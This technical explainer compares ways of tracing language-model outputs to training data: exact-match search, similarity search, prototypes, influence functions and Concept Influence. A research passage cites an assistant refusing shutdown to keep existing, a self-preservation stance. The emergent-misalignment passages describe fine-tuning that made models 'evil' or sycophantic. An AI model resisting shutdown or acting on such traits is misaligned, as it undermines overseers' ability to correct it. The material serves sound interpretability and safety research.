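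The same list gives the longest match from any starting point in a single lookup. Suppose a model writes "outstanding in his field and the crows agreed", and the training data doesn't contain this phrase. The lookup ends at the gap where the phrase would go, perhaps between these two entries:

> outstanding in his field and everyone laughed

> outstanding in his field because he never moved

No other entry can share more opening words with the output than the better match of these two neighbours. The first shares five and the second four, so the longest match is "outstanding in his field and". OLMoTrace runs this lookup from every token of the answer in parallel and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It also rejects matches that continue past a full stop or a line break.

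Most of the remaining matches are dull, because any long answer contains phrases like "at the end of the". The program therefore keeps only the least probable spans, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. To estimate a span's probability, it multiplies together the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data:

$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_i P(w_i)$$

If each word of "at the end of the" had a frequency of 1 in 50, the phrase would score about 1 in 310 million. If "scarecrow" had a frequency of 1 in 2 million and "award" 1 in 20,000, "scarecrow award" would score 1 in 40 billion. The program would keep "scarecrow award" first because its score is lower. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

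For each span it keeps, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten passages. It then ranks the documents with BM25, the formula that counts shared words, using the user's prompt and the whole answer as the query. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 real conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens. It ran on one machine with no graphics processors but 40 terabytes of fast disk.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a page about heart attacks would score 0, and a page about a symptom specific to breast cancer would score 3. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Of the first documents, 63% scored 2 or 3, meaning they were on the right topic. A human expert who scored an earlier version gave similar averages of 1.90 and 1.43.

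So more than a third of the first-ranked documents shared an unusual phrase with the answer but were about something else or something much broader. The chess club minutes, with their 16th president named after Abraham Lincoln, are an invented example of this. The scores also measure only whether the topic matches, and a document on the right topic may have had no effect on the model.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes or as evidence. They do suggest, as a heuristic, that training texts that share words with the output are likely to have influenced it, and this is plausible for long, rare spans. The heuristic is weaker when the wording is standard, as in one of their own examples. An OLMo model solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found one line of its working word for word in the training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose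 4 things from 10. The model may have memorised it, but anyone who does this calculation in standard notation will write nearly the same line, so we would also expect the match if the model had learned the method from other examples.

Very common statements cause a different problem. Most spans OLMoTrace finds occur ten times or fewer in the training data, but when a span occurs more often, the program picks ten occurrences at random. "Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president" probably occurs thousands of times in a web-scale corpus. A user would see ten of them, and another search could show ten different ones.

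Exact matching also misses any source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this on computer code in which the names of variables and functions had changed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. The score is 100 if the true source always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second. Each changed name interrupts the match, and the short fragments between the names occur in many documents. Exact matching has the same weakness with prose. For example, the auction catalogue that mentions fifteen presidents before Lincoln supports the Lincoln sentence but shares hardly any words with it apart from his name.

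### How Steerling-8B searches by similarity

A similarity search can find the catalogue in principle, because it compares vectors instead of words. Guide Labs needed almost no extra computation to get the vectors for its training data, because the annotator that labelled the corpus with Atlas concepts already produces them. The annotator's encoder, a fine-tuned version of the small public model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Madsen and colleagues saved these vectors while the annotator processed the 11 billion chunks, then built the search index from them.

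When Steerling-8B has written an answer, the program first cuts it into chunks. It can do this because the model writes a special marker at the end of each chunk, as it learned to do from its training text. The program then runs each chunk through the model, which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at every token, and averages them:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Here $x$ is the chunk, $T$ is its number of tokens and $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$.

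The average can't go straight into the index. It has 4,096 numbers where the index has 1,024, and even with equal lengths, the two models would use their numbers in unrelated ways. A small network $g$, with about 15 million parameters, translates between them. Its training data consists of chunks for which both vectors are available. For each chunk, the network receives Steerling-8B's average $r(x)$ and tries to output the encoder's vector $e(x)$ for the same text. The loss is

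$$L = 1 - \cos\big(g(r(x)),\, e(x)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss is zero when the network reproduces the direction of the encoder's vector exactly.

Finally, the program searches the index for the vectors with the highest cosine similarity to $g(r(x))$ and returns their chunks as the sources. Each chunk has an identifier that leads to the original document, which a user can read.

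### Fitting the index on a disk

A number in full precision takes 4 bytes, so each vector in the index takes 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 bytes. (That this equals the length of a hidden state is a coincidence.) For the whole corpus, this comes to

$$11 \times 10^9 \times 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} \approx 45 \text{ TB}$$

Comparing every output with 45 terabytes of vectors would be slow and expensive. Madsen and colleagues therefore compressed each vector to 64 bytes with a method called product quantization. In its usual form, the method would cut the 1,024 numbers into 64 pieces of 16 numbers each, and replace each piece with the most similar of 256 standard pieces. One byte is enough to record which of the 256 it was. The total is then

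$$11 \times 10^9 \times 64 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.70 \text{ TB}$$

The finished index takes up 808 GB. Most of the extra 100 GB is probably identifiers, since an 8-byte identifier for each of 11 billion chunks would add 88 GB.

The index also sorts the vectors into clusters, and the program compares a query only with the vectors in the nearest few clusters. This makes the search much faster, but the program can miss a close passage in a cluster it skipped.

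### One set of sources for every token in a chunk

Averaging the hidden states leaves one vector for the whole chunk, so every token in the chunk gets the same sources, even though concept contributions differ from token to token. Steerling-8B's training chunks are about 150 tokens long, roughly the length of a short paragraph. If the model writes one chunk about Lincoln's birth, presidency and assassination, then "Kentucky", "16" and "theatre" will all have the same list of passages.

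Averaging also makes the search insensitive to details. In a chunk of 100 tokens, each hidden state makes up one hundredth of the average. If the model wrote "15th" instead of "16th", the hidden states near the number would change, but the average would probably move only a little and the search would return much the same passages. This is a serious weakness when the goal is to find where a wrong number came from.

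### Whether the sources depend on the model at all

The score that the search gives to a training passage $D$ is

$$\text{score}(x, D) = \cos\big(g(r(x)),\, e(D)\big)$$

Steerling-8B appears in this formula only through $r(x)$. But training teaches the network $g$ to turn $r(x)$ into $e(x)$. If the network did so perfectly, the score would become

$$\text{score}(x, D) = \cos\big(e(x),\, e(D)\big)$$

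and Steerling-8B would have dropped out. The encoder alone could produce the same list from the text of the output. The sources would be the same if GPT-6 had written the sentence, or if a person had typed it without having read any of the passages.

The real network is imperfect, so its lists will differ somewhat from the encoder's, but training penalizes any difference. If Steerling-8B's hidden states contain information about how it came to write a sentence, beyond what the encoder can extract from the text, the network learns to discard that information. And because the program runs the finished chunk through the model again, a scarecrow joke that a user pasted in would presumably get the same sources as one the model made up.

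The concepts also seem to have no direct role in the search. Madsen and colleagues form the averaged vector from the known, unknown and residual parts of the hidden state. If the program simply adds those parts, the sum is the original hidden state, so splitting it into concepts doesn't affect the search.

Madsen and colleagues argue that similarity search suits Steerling-8B because its representations are aligned with concepts, so nearby chunks tend to share concepts. The conclusion may well be true, but for a different reason. The program measures distances among vectors from the encoder, which learned to predict Atlas labels as part of the annotator. Chunks with the same labels should therefore lie close together in the index, regardless of how Steerling-8B represents them.

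The paper itself contains a condition that this design fails. In their definition of training data attribution, Madsen and colleagues use the model's own encoder for both the output and the training passages:

$$\text{score}(x, D) = \cos\big(r(x),\, r(D)\big)$$

They explain that similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's actual representation, "not an externally imposed metric". They write that this is guaranteed when the encoder used for retrieval is the one that feeds into prediction. But they later say that "a different model" produced the vectors in the search index, so the guarantee applies only to the method as they define it, not to the search they describe.

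To meet the condition in full, Guide Labs would have to run all 11 billion chunks through Steerling-8B itself. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model over text takes about a third of the computation of training it on the same text, so building the index would take roughly a third as much computation as pretraining. To use less computation, the program could find a thousand candidates with the present index, run only those through Steerling-8B, and rank them by the similarity of their hidden states. It would still miss any passage that the index didn't place among the candidates.

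Guide Labs could also easily test how much the model matters now. It could give the same output text directly to the encoder and count how many of the top ten sources match those from Steerling-8B. If nearly all of them do, the trace depends on the text alone. Outsiders can't easily run this comparison, because Guide Labs' public code "doesn't directly support training data attribution". The core of OLMoTrace, by contrast, is open source.

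The search is still useful for finding related reading or checking whether the training data covered a subject. The index holds only text from Steerling-8B's training data, so the model could have learned from any retrieved passage. But that isn't enough to explain why this particular model wrote the sentence.

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a model developed partly at Guide Labs that ties its predictions more closely to the training data. PRISM uses prototypes instead of concepts. Each prototype is a vector that training pulls towards the hidden states of real training tokens. At each position, the model compares its hidden state with all the prototypes and keeps the closest, for example 32 out of 16,384. Each of these adds its own contribution to the logits, and a residual makes up the rest.

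To find training text for a token, a user looks up the training positions closest to the prototypes behind it. Both sides of this comparison use PRISM's own hidden states, so the search meets the condition that Steerling-8B's search fails. Each token also gets its own sources. On benchmarks, PRISM models matched ordinary models of the same size or stayed within 2.5 percentage points of them on average.

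But a prototype is the centre of a cluster, not a stored passage. Earlier image classifiers of this kind replaced each prototype with the nearest training example. Ley and colleagues left that step out because a position in a text usually has several plausible next tokens. A user therefore sees only a few passages from a cluster that could be very large, and the rest may matter more in total. PRISM also works only on single tokens so far. Ley and colleagues leave open whether these traces can be combined into a sensible trace for a passage, which is the level at which Steerling-8B works. Their largest model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, less than 4% as many as Steerling-8B.

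### What the recall test measured

Madsen and colleagues report one accuracy figure for the index, a recall of 96.8%. They used 1,000 chunks already in the index as queries, and for 968 of them the search returned the same chunk among its top ten results.

An exact search would put nearly every chunk first in its own results, because nothing is closer to a vector than itself. The test therefore measures the loss from compression, which is small. Some of the 32 failures may be harmless, because web text contains many near-copies, and ten near-copies of a chunk could push the original off the list.

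The figure is probably too optimistic for real outputs, though. The test used indexed chunks as their own queries and searched the 16 clusters nearest to each query. Each chunk is stored in the cluster nearest to it, so the search always included the right cluster. A new sentence from Steerling-8B isn't in the index, and its closest passages could be spread over many clusters, some of which the search might skip.

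The test also leaves out the mapping network, because the queries were already encoder vectors. A fuller test would start with text that Steerling-8B wrote, send it through the network, and compare the results with those of an exact search. Even a perfect score on that test would show only that the search finds the nearest passages, not that they influenced the output.

### What a high similarity score returns

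The February demonstration showed how an output's concepts were distributed across source collections such as ArXiv, but it didn't show any passages. Guide Labs described this as showing where the model's knowledge "originates". But the distribution depends heavily on each collection's subject and, unless someone corrects for it, on its size. A physics concept will be linked to ArXiv even if the model learned the fact in question elsewhere.

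Later examples do show passages. The clearest is in the June version of the Steerling-8B paper. A user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The model advises against it, recommends diversifying, and warns that holding only one stock brings "systemic risk". Madsen and colleagues show three retrieved passages, each with a similarity of 0.96. The first warns about missing a good moment to enter the market. The second recommends having reasonable expectations and preparing for turbulent times. The third describes a person with $500,000 in stocks and another $500,000 available to invest "through margin" (with borrowed money).

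All three excerpts are about investing and address the reader as "you", as the answer does. "Second-Person Address" is among the top concepts for the output. So the search found text with a similar subject and tone. But the excerpts are poor support for the model's advice, because none of them advises against putting everything into one stock, and investing with borrowed money would normally increase a person's risk.

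The answer also misuses the term "systemic risk", which means the danger that the whole financial system fails. The danger of owning a single company's shares is usually called specific or unsystematic risk. A good trace could help an engineer find the pages where the model picked up the wrong term, or learn that no such pages exist and the model mixed up two similar words. The three excerpts don't mention either term, so an exact-match search for "systemic risk" near "one stock" would be a better place to start.

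A cosine of 0.96 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of other passages. It doesn't mean "96% certain" or "96% of the way to a perfect source". The score would be impressive if a random page about money typically scored 0.60, but not if it typically scored 0.93. With 11 billion chunks to choose from, the best few will be fairly close to almost any ordinary sentence about personal finance. When three passages have the same score to two decimal places, rounding errors from the compression could easily decide which one comes first.

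The examples in Guide Labs' March post vary in quality. One output states that cognitive biases can lead to irrational investment choices. The retrieved passage reports that investors often fail to make rational choices because of their cognitive, social and psychological biases. The passage supports the output's claim in different words, so an exact-match search might well have missed it.

The example for reasoning is much weaker. In the output, the model proposes to prove by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational. Such a proof starts by assuming the opposite, that $\sqrt{2} = a/b$ with the fraction in lowest terms. Then $a^2 = 2b^2$, so $a$ is even and can be written as $2c$. That gives $b^2 = 2c^2$, so $b$ is even too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms.

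The passage that Guide Labs retrieved for this sentence is about disproof by counterexample, which is a different technique. One example, such as 9, can refute the claim that all odd numbers are prime, but no single example could show that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, because the proof has to rule out every fraction. The passage doesn't mention square roots, irrational numbers or contradiction. It seems to be a row of blog previews, since "Continue reading" appears twice, and one preview is for a post called "Changing culture through language".

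The post presents this as tracing logical reasoning to specific training data, and adds that abstract reasoning traces to textbooks and problem sets. The passage is from neither a textbook nor a problem set. It and the output are both broadly about methods of proof, so an encoder would plausibly place them close together. But Steerling-8B's training data includes a large amount of mathematics, and "the square root of 2 is irrational" is a common phrase. An exact-match search for those words would almost certainly have found pages that state the theorem, many of them with the proof.

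## Estimating which training examples influenced a concept or token

The direct way to measure a passage's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two models, but doing this for each of eleven billion chunks would be too expensive. An **influence function** instead estimates the result from the trained model's gradients. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

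### The effect of a little more weight

The goal of training is to find the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $J(\theta)$ over all $N$ training passages. Suppose training finds them exactly, and call them $\theta^*$. Because $\theta^*$ minimizes $J$, the gradient of $J$ is zero there.

Now give one passage $z$ slightly more weight by adding $\varepsilon$ times its own loss, $L(z, \theta)$, to the average. If $\varepsilon = 1/N$, this is the same as adding a second copy of the passage, and if $\varepsilon = -1/N$, it is the same as deleting it. The bottom of the valley moves by a small step $\Delta$, and the gradient at the new bottom is zero again:

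$$\nabla J(\theta^* + \Delta) + \varepsilon \, \nabla L(z, \theta^* + \Delta) = 0$$

Two approximations make this solvable. For a small step, the gradient of $J$ grows from zero in proportion to the step, so the first term is about $H\Delta$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the curvature of the valley in every direction. In the second term, $\varepsilon$ is already tiny, so the gradient at $\theta^*$ will do. That leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla L(z) \approx 0$, and therefore

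$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon \, H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

This is how the parameters move. To find the effect on an output, choose a quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters, such as the log-probability of "16" just before "th president" in the Lincoln sentence. It changes by its own gradient times the step. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

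When $f$ is a log-probability, a positive score means that giving the passage more weight makes the output more likely and deleting it makes the output less likely. Other papers use the loss on the output as $f$, which reverses the sign of the score, and some omit the minus sign at the front of the formula. A reader therefore has to check the convention to know whether a passage with a score of −3 made the output more or less likely.

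The derivation assumes that the valley has a single lowest point and that training reached it. It also assumes that the valley curves upwards in every direction, since otherwise $H^{-1}$ may not exist, and that the change in weight is small enough for straight-line approximations to hold.

### A case with two parameters

A toy model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The gradient of the loss is $q = (1, 1)$ on the output, $(5, 0)$ on passage A, and $(0, 1)$ on passage B. Because $q$ is the gradient of a loss, the two minus signs cancel, and the influence of a passage $z$ on the output's log-probability is $q^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$.

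| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Raw product with $q$ | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient divided by curvature | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Influence | 0.5 | 1 |

The raw product ranks A first, but the influence score ranks B first. Curvature is high along the first parameter because moving it would raise the loss on many other training passages. A therefore moves that parameter only half as far as B moves its own, even though A's gradient is five times as large.

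Researchers add a small number $\lambda$, called damping, to every curvature so that none of them is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores 5/11 and B scores 1/2, so B is still ahead. With $\lambda = 2$, A scores 5/12 and B scores 1/3, so A is ahead. The ranking changes at $\lambda = 1.25$, even though the model and data stay the same.

For a model with eight billion parameters, such as Steerling-8B, the Hessian would have about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. No computer could store that matrix, let alone invert it, so every influence score for a large language model depends on a simplified version of it.

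### What the scores estimate in a neural network

Neural networks violate most of the assumptions. Their loss has many low points instead of one, developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, and the Hessian can have zero or negative curvature. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, which adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $G$. Here $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a similar measure of curvature that is never negative.

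Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested whether the resulting scores still predict the effect of deleting an example. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, deleted one random training example at a time and trained again. They then compared the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones. A correlation of 1 would be perfect:

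| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | Local edit (PBRF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Most people reading an influence score have the first column's comparison in mind, but the scores are close to useless for it. Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch into five parts, three of them much larger than the other two. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the finished ones. Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were. If the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. The two smaller parts come from the straight-line approximation and from solving the matrix equation only roughly.

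So the arithmetic is mostly fine, but it answers a different question. Bae and colleagues named the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, which is the last column of the table. In the version for adding weight to a passage, it is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

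Here $\theta^s$ are the finished model's parameters, and $D_i$ measures how far the predictions on training passage $i$ have moved from the finished model's predictions. The PBRF edits the finished model to fit $z$ slightly better (or worse), while penalising changes to its other predictions and its parameters.

An influence score for a neural network therefore estimates the effect of a local edit, and is only indirect evidence of what retraining without the passage would do. Bae and colleagues argue that the local edit is sometimes the better target, because the effect of longer training can obscure the effect of a single example. Their argument is reasonable for finding mislabelled data, but less so for claiming that a passage "drove" an output.

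Researchers have largely accepted this reading. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

### Scaling up to 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, the largest models analysed with influence functions had about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

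Their first problem was the curvature matrix. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and so about 17 million parameters. Its full curvature matrix would have $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. EK-FAC builds an approximation from two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do:

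$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

The program rotates a gradient onto a set of axes derived from these two matrices, divides each coordinate by the curvature along that axis plus $\lambda$, and rotates the result back. This is in effect the same calculation as in the two-parameter case above, but with 17 million parameters. The "E" in the name stands for eigenvalue correction, which means the program measures the curvature along each axis from data instead of inferring it from $A$ and $S$.

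Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower standard method and clearly better than the raw product of gradients. For the 810-million-parameter model, the passages that the raw product ranked highest were not noticeably related to the query.

The second problem was that a score needs the gradient of every candidate passage, and computing these for the whole corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. One remedy was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is fast, but it misses influential passages that are worded differently. The other was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compute each training gradient once and compare it with all of them. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million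 sequences of 512 tokens, which is about 5 billion tokens and a small part of the training data.

They found that influence is spread widely but unevenly. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences had between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the query.

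The top-ranked training sequences differed with model size. In one query, an assistant refused to be shut down, saying it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, all the top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the answer, and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Neither shared much wording with the answer, so an exact-match search would have missed both.

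Word order mattered more than expected, since a training sequence had noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. A page that reads "The 16th president was Abraham Lincoln" would then do little to make a model write "16" after Lincoln's name, even though it states the same fact. These models all process text from left to right. Steerling-8B fills gaps inside a block of text, so order may matter less for it, but that would need testing.

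Influence was also spread about evenly across the layers when averaged over queries. Passages with similar wording had more influence in the lower and upper layers, and passages with similar themes had more in the middle layers. Calculating influence from one layer alone, a common shortcut, therefore risks missing whole types of influential passages.

The published examples make the method's rankings look more sensible than they were. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences that owed nearly all of their influence to a few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query. They marked extreme cases as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked sequence among the rest, but left open whether the marked sequences were errors or real effects. The scores also cover only the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters, and only pretraining, so they leave out whatever the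 assistant learned in later training.

### Influence on a concept

All of these scores start from one particular output, and that makes the results depend on its wording. If a model gives a cruel answer that happens to mention privacy law, the gradient of that answer reflects the privacy law as well as the cruelty. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a paper from the safety organisation FAR.AI and others, replace the output with a concept. They take a direction $v$ in one layer of the model, from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and measure how strongly the hidden state $a(x)$ points along it for a test input $x$:

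$$f_v(x) = v^{\top} a(x)$$

The rest of the derivation goes through unchanged, because it works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A positive score now means that more weight on passage $z$ would make the concept more active. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, so it would rank the passages in reverse.) The method still needs test inputs, because a concept's activity can only be measured on inputs where it is active. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge had rated as showing the trait most strongly.

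They then derive cheaper versions by leaving things out. The first step is to treat the curvature as equal in all directions, which removes $H^{-1}$. The second is to rewrite both parameter gradients in terms of hidden states:

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^{\top} J_x J_z^{\top} \, \nabla_a L(z)$$

The matrix $J_x$ describes how the hidden state for $x$ responds to each parameter, and $J_z$ does the same for the training passage. Their product determines how far a lesson learned from $z$ carries over to $x$. The third step drops that product, leaving only whether a lower loss on $z$ would push the hidden state for $z$ itself along $v$. Two existing methods approximate this push without any gradients:

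$$\text{projection difference} = v^{\top}\big[a(z) - a(z')\big], \qquad \text{vector filter} = v^{\top} a(z)$$

Here $z'$ is the same prompt with the model's own answer in place of the training answer. Suppose a training answer measures 0.8 along the direction for "evil", and the untrained model's own answer also measures 0.8. The model has little to learn from this training example, and the projection difference is 0, but the vector filter still ranks it highly.

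Kowal and colleagues describe these as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. This description is generous, because the derivation doesn't show that the dropped terms are small. The vector filter in particular is a similarity score that differs from the searches in the previous section mainly in using the model's own hidden states and a named direction.

### Finding the data behind bad behaviour

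The experiments used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on each of four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Each dataset was mixed half and half with harmless versions. A language model rated how "evil" or sycophantic the resulting models were. The researchers then ranked the training examples with each method, removed some of them and retrained the models.

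For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence gave the best rankings on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times higher. For sycophancy, projection difference, which needs less compute, was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

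Kowal and colleagues give an example of the problem with wording. Asked about revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification and freedom of speech. The researchers grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features and added up the influence of each group. Ordinary influence functions identified groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence identified groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, with most of that influence coming from the harmful half of the data. The paper reports that Concept Influence's top group scored almost 2,000 times higher than the top group for ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means very little because one score measures a change in a concept's activation and the other a change in loss.

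The speed comparison covers 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4× |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 | – |

The full method is no faster than the one it replaces, even without counting the time to prepare the curvature matrix. Only the versions that leave out the curvature are faster. At these rates, scoring Steerling-8B's 11 billion chunks for a single concept would take the same machine about 400 years with Concept Influence and about 20 years with the vector filter. Both are practical for fine-tuning data, which may have only a few thousand examples.

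The methods that use less compute can fail when the training data doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes. In one training example with a wrong mathematics answer, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer doubles 48 instead of halving it. Nothing about that text is evil, so there is no reason to expect its hidden state to point along the evil direction. On this dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and the projection difference became less reliable than the gradient-based methods. A likely reason is that the product $J_x J_z^{\top}$ was dropped, which is the part of the formula that links a training example about clips to an answer about revenge.

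On ordinary data, the methods that need little compute can be the better choice. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. When the model was trained on only the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked as safest, it still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Similarity is enough to identify toxic conversations in this data because they tend to look toxic.

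The same problem is easier to see in image generators. Given a pencil drawing of Pikachu, ordinary attribution methods tend to return other pencil drawings, but the owner of Pikachu wants to know which training images taught the model the character. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) isolates the concept by comparing the model's prediction for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its prediction for "pencil drawing". The difference gives a direction for Pikachu alone, and the method computes each training image's influence on that direction. It can do this for a concept in general or for the concept as it appears in one image. In the second case, a search for the dog in a picture of a bulldog returns bulldogs.

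Influence on a concept may also be spread too widely for a short list of training examples to be useful. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Nicholas Konz and colleagues removed the 10,000 images that had contributed most to a concept in an image classifier, then retrained the classifier. The concept reappeared in the same part of the network.

### From a concept to a token

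Concept Influence stops at the concept. To explain a token, a trace also has to cover the step from the concept to the logit, and a concept bottleneck makes that step unusually easy to write down. In Steerling-8B, the known concept $i$ adds $C_i = k_i \, (K_i^{\top} W_y)$ to the logit of token $y$. If extra weight on a passage changes the parameters slightly, the contribution changes by

$$\delta C_i \approx \delta k_i \, (K_i^{\top} W_y) + k_i \, \delta (K_i^{\top} W_y)$$

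The first term covers passages that teach the model when "US presidents" is present, and the second covers those that teach it which tokens the concept should make more likely. In the earlier example, an activation of 0.8 and a product of 1.5 gave a contribution of 1.2 to the logit of "16". If a passage raises the activation by 0.01 and the product by 0.02, the contribution grows by 0.015 + 0.016 = 0.031. A score for the concept's activation alone would leave out the 0.016, which is more than half of the increase.

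The logit is the sum of a term for each concept and a residual term, and influence is additive, so a passage's total influence on the logit of "16" divides exactly into its influence on each term. An engineer could see that a page about Buchanan acts mainly through "US presidents", and could subtract the page's influence on the logit of "15" from its influence on the logit of "16" to check whether it raises the correct answer more. This would trace a token through concepts to training data, subject to the limits of the influence formula. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed for the gradients and the curvature.

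A method can use both concepts and influence functions without tracing concepts to training examples. *CLIF* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies both to classifiers that predict a restaurant review's star rating from concepts such as food and service. It computes the influence of training reviews on a prediction and, separately, a score for each concept's effect on that prediction. The formula for the second score contains no training example, so it cannot identify the reviews from which the model learned a concept. For one review that praised the service and promised a return visit, the most influential training review had much the same content. This result is sensible, but a similarity search would probably have found that training review too.

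### Cached scores in PRISM

PRISM, the prototype model from Harvard and Guide Labs, reduces the computation needed by changing the model. Ley and colleagues designed its last layer so that influence would be easy to compute there. They trained the model with two clustering losses, one that pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch and one that pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype.

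A small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, shows the effect. When the model was trained without these two losses, the prototype that contributed most to its prediction in the sentence "she made a big, yummy cake" favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child", whereas with them it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". The model's loss rose only slightly, from 1.244 to 1.251.

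The same losses make the curvature simpler. When two prototypes are often active together, moving one changes how far the other should move, and the curvature matrix has a large entry linking them. Clustering weakens these links by giving each prototype its own neighbourhood. Approximation errors grow with the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which was 10 in the two-parameter case. Ley and colleagues measured it for a matrix that describes the links between prototypes, and it fell from about 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering. Once the links are weak, the program can also ignore them and divide by one curvature per prototype.

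To score a training token against a query token, PRISM treats only the prototypes as adjustable. It first computes a vector $u_i$ for each prototype $i$, which is the gradient of the query's loss corrected for curvature. The main part of the training token's gradient then has a short formula:

$$g_i = a_i \Big( \sum_{w} \pi_w W_w - W_y \Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of prototype $i$ at the training token's position, $y$ is the token that came next in the training text, and $\pi$ is the prediction the prototypes would have made by themselves. The bracket is the difference between the average output vector the prototypes predicted and the one they should have predicted. The score is the sum of $u_i^{\top} g_i$ over the prototypes that were active at the training position.

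This formula needs no new gradient from the training text. The program can process the corpus once and, for each position, store a small record of the active prototypes, their activations, the next token and a summary of the prediction. Each new query then needs only a few multiplications per record.

Ley and colleagues tested PRISM on a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters. They used five query contexts with four to eight target tokens each, and added up the token scores to rank whole training sequences. With cached scores, PRISM was about 470 times as fast per query as EK-FAC on the same graphics processor. Without the cache, it was only about twice as fast, because it had to run the model over the training text again.

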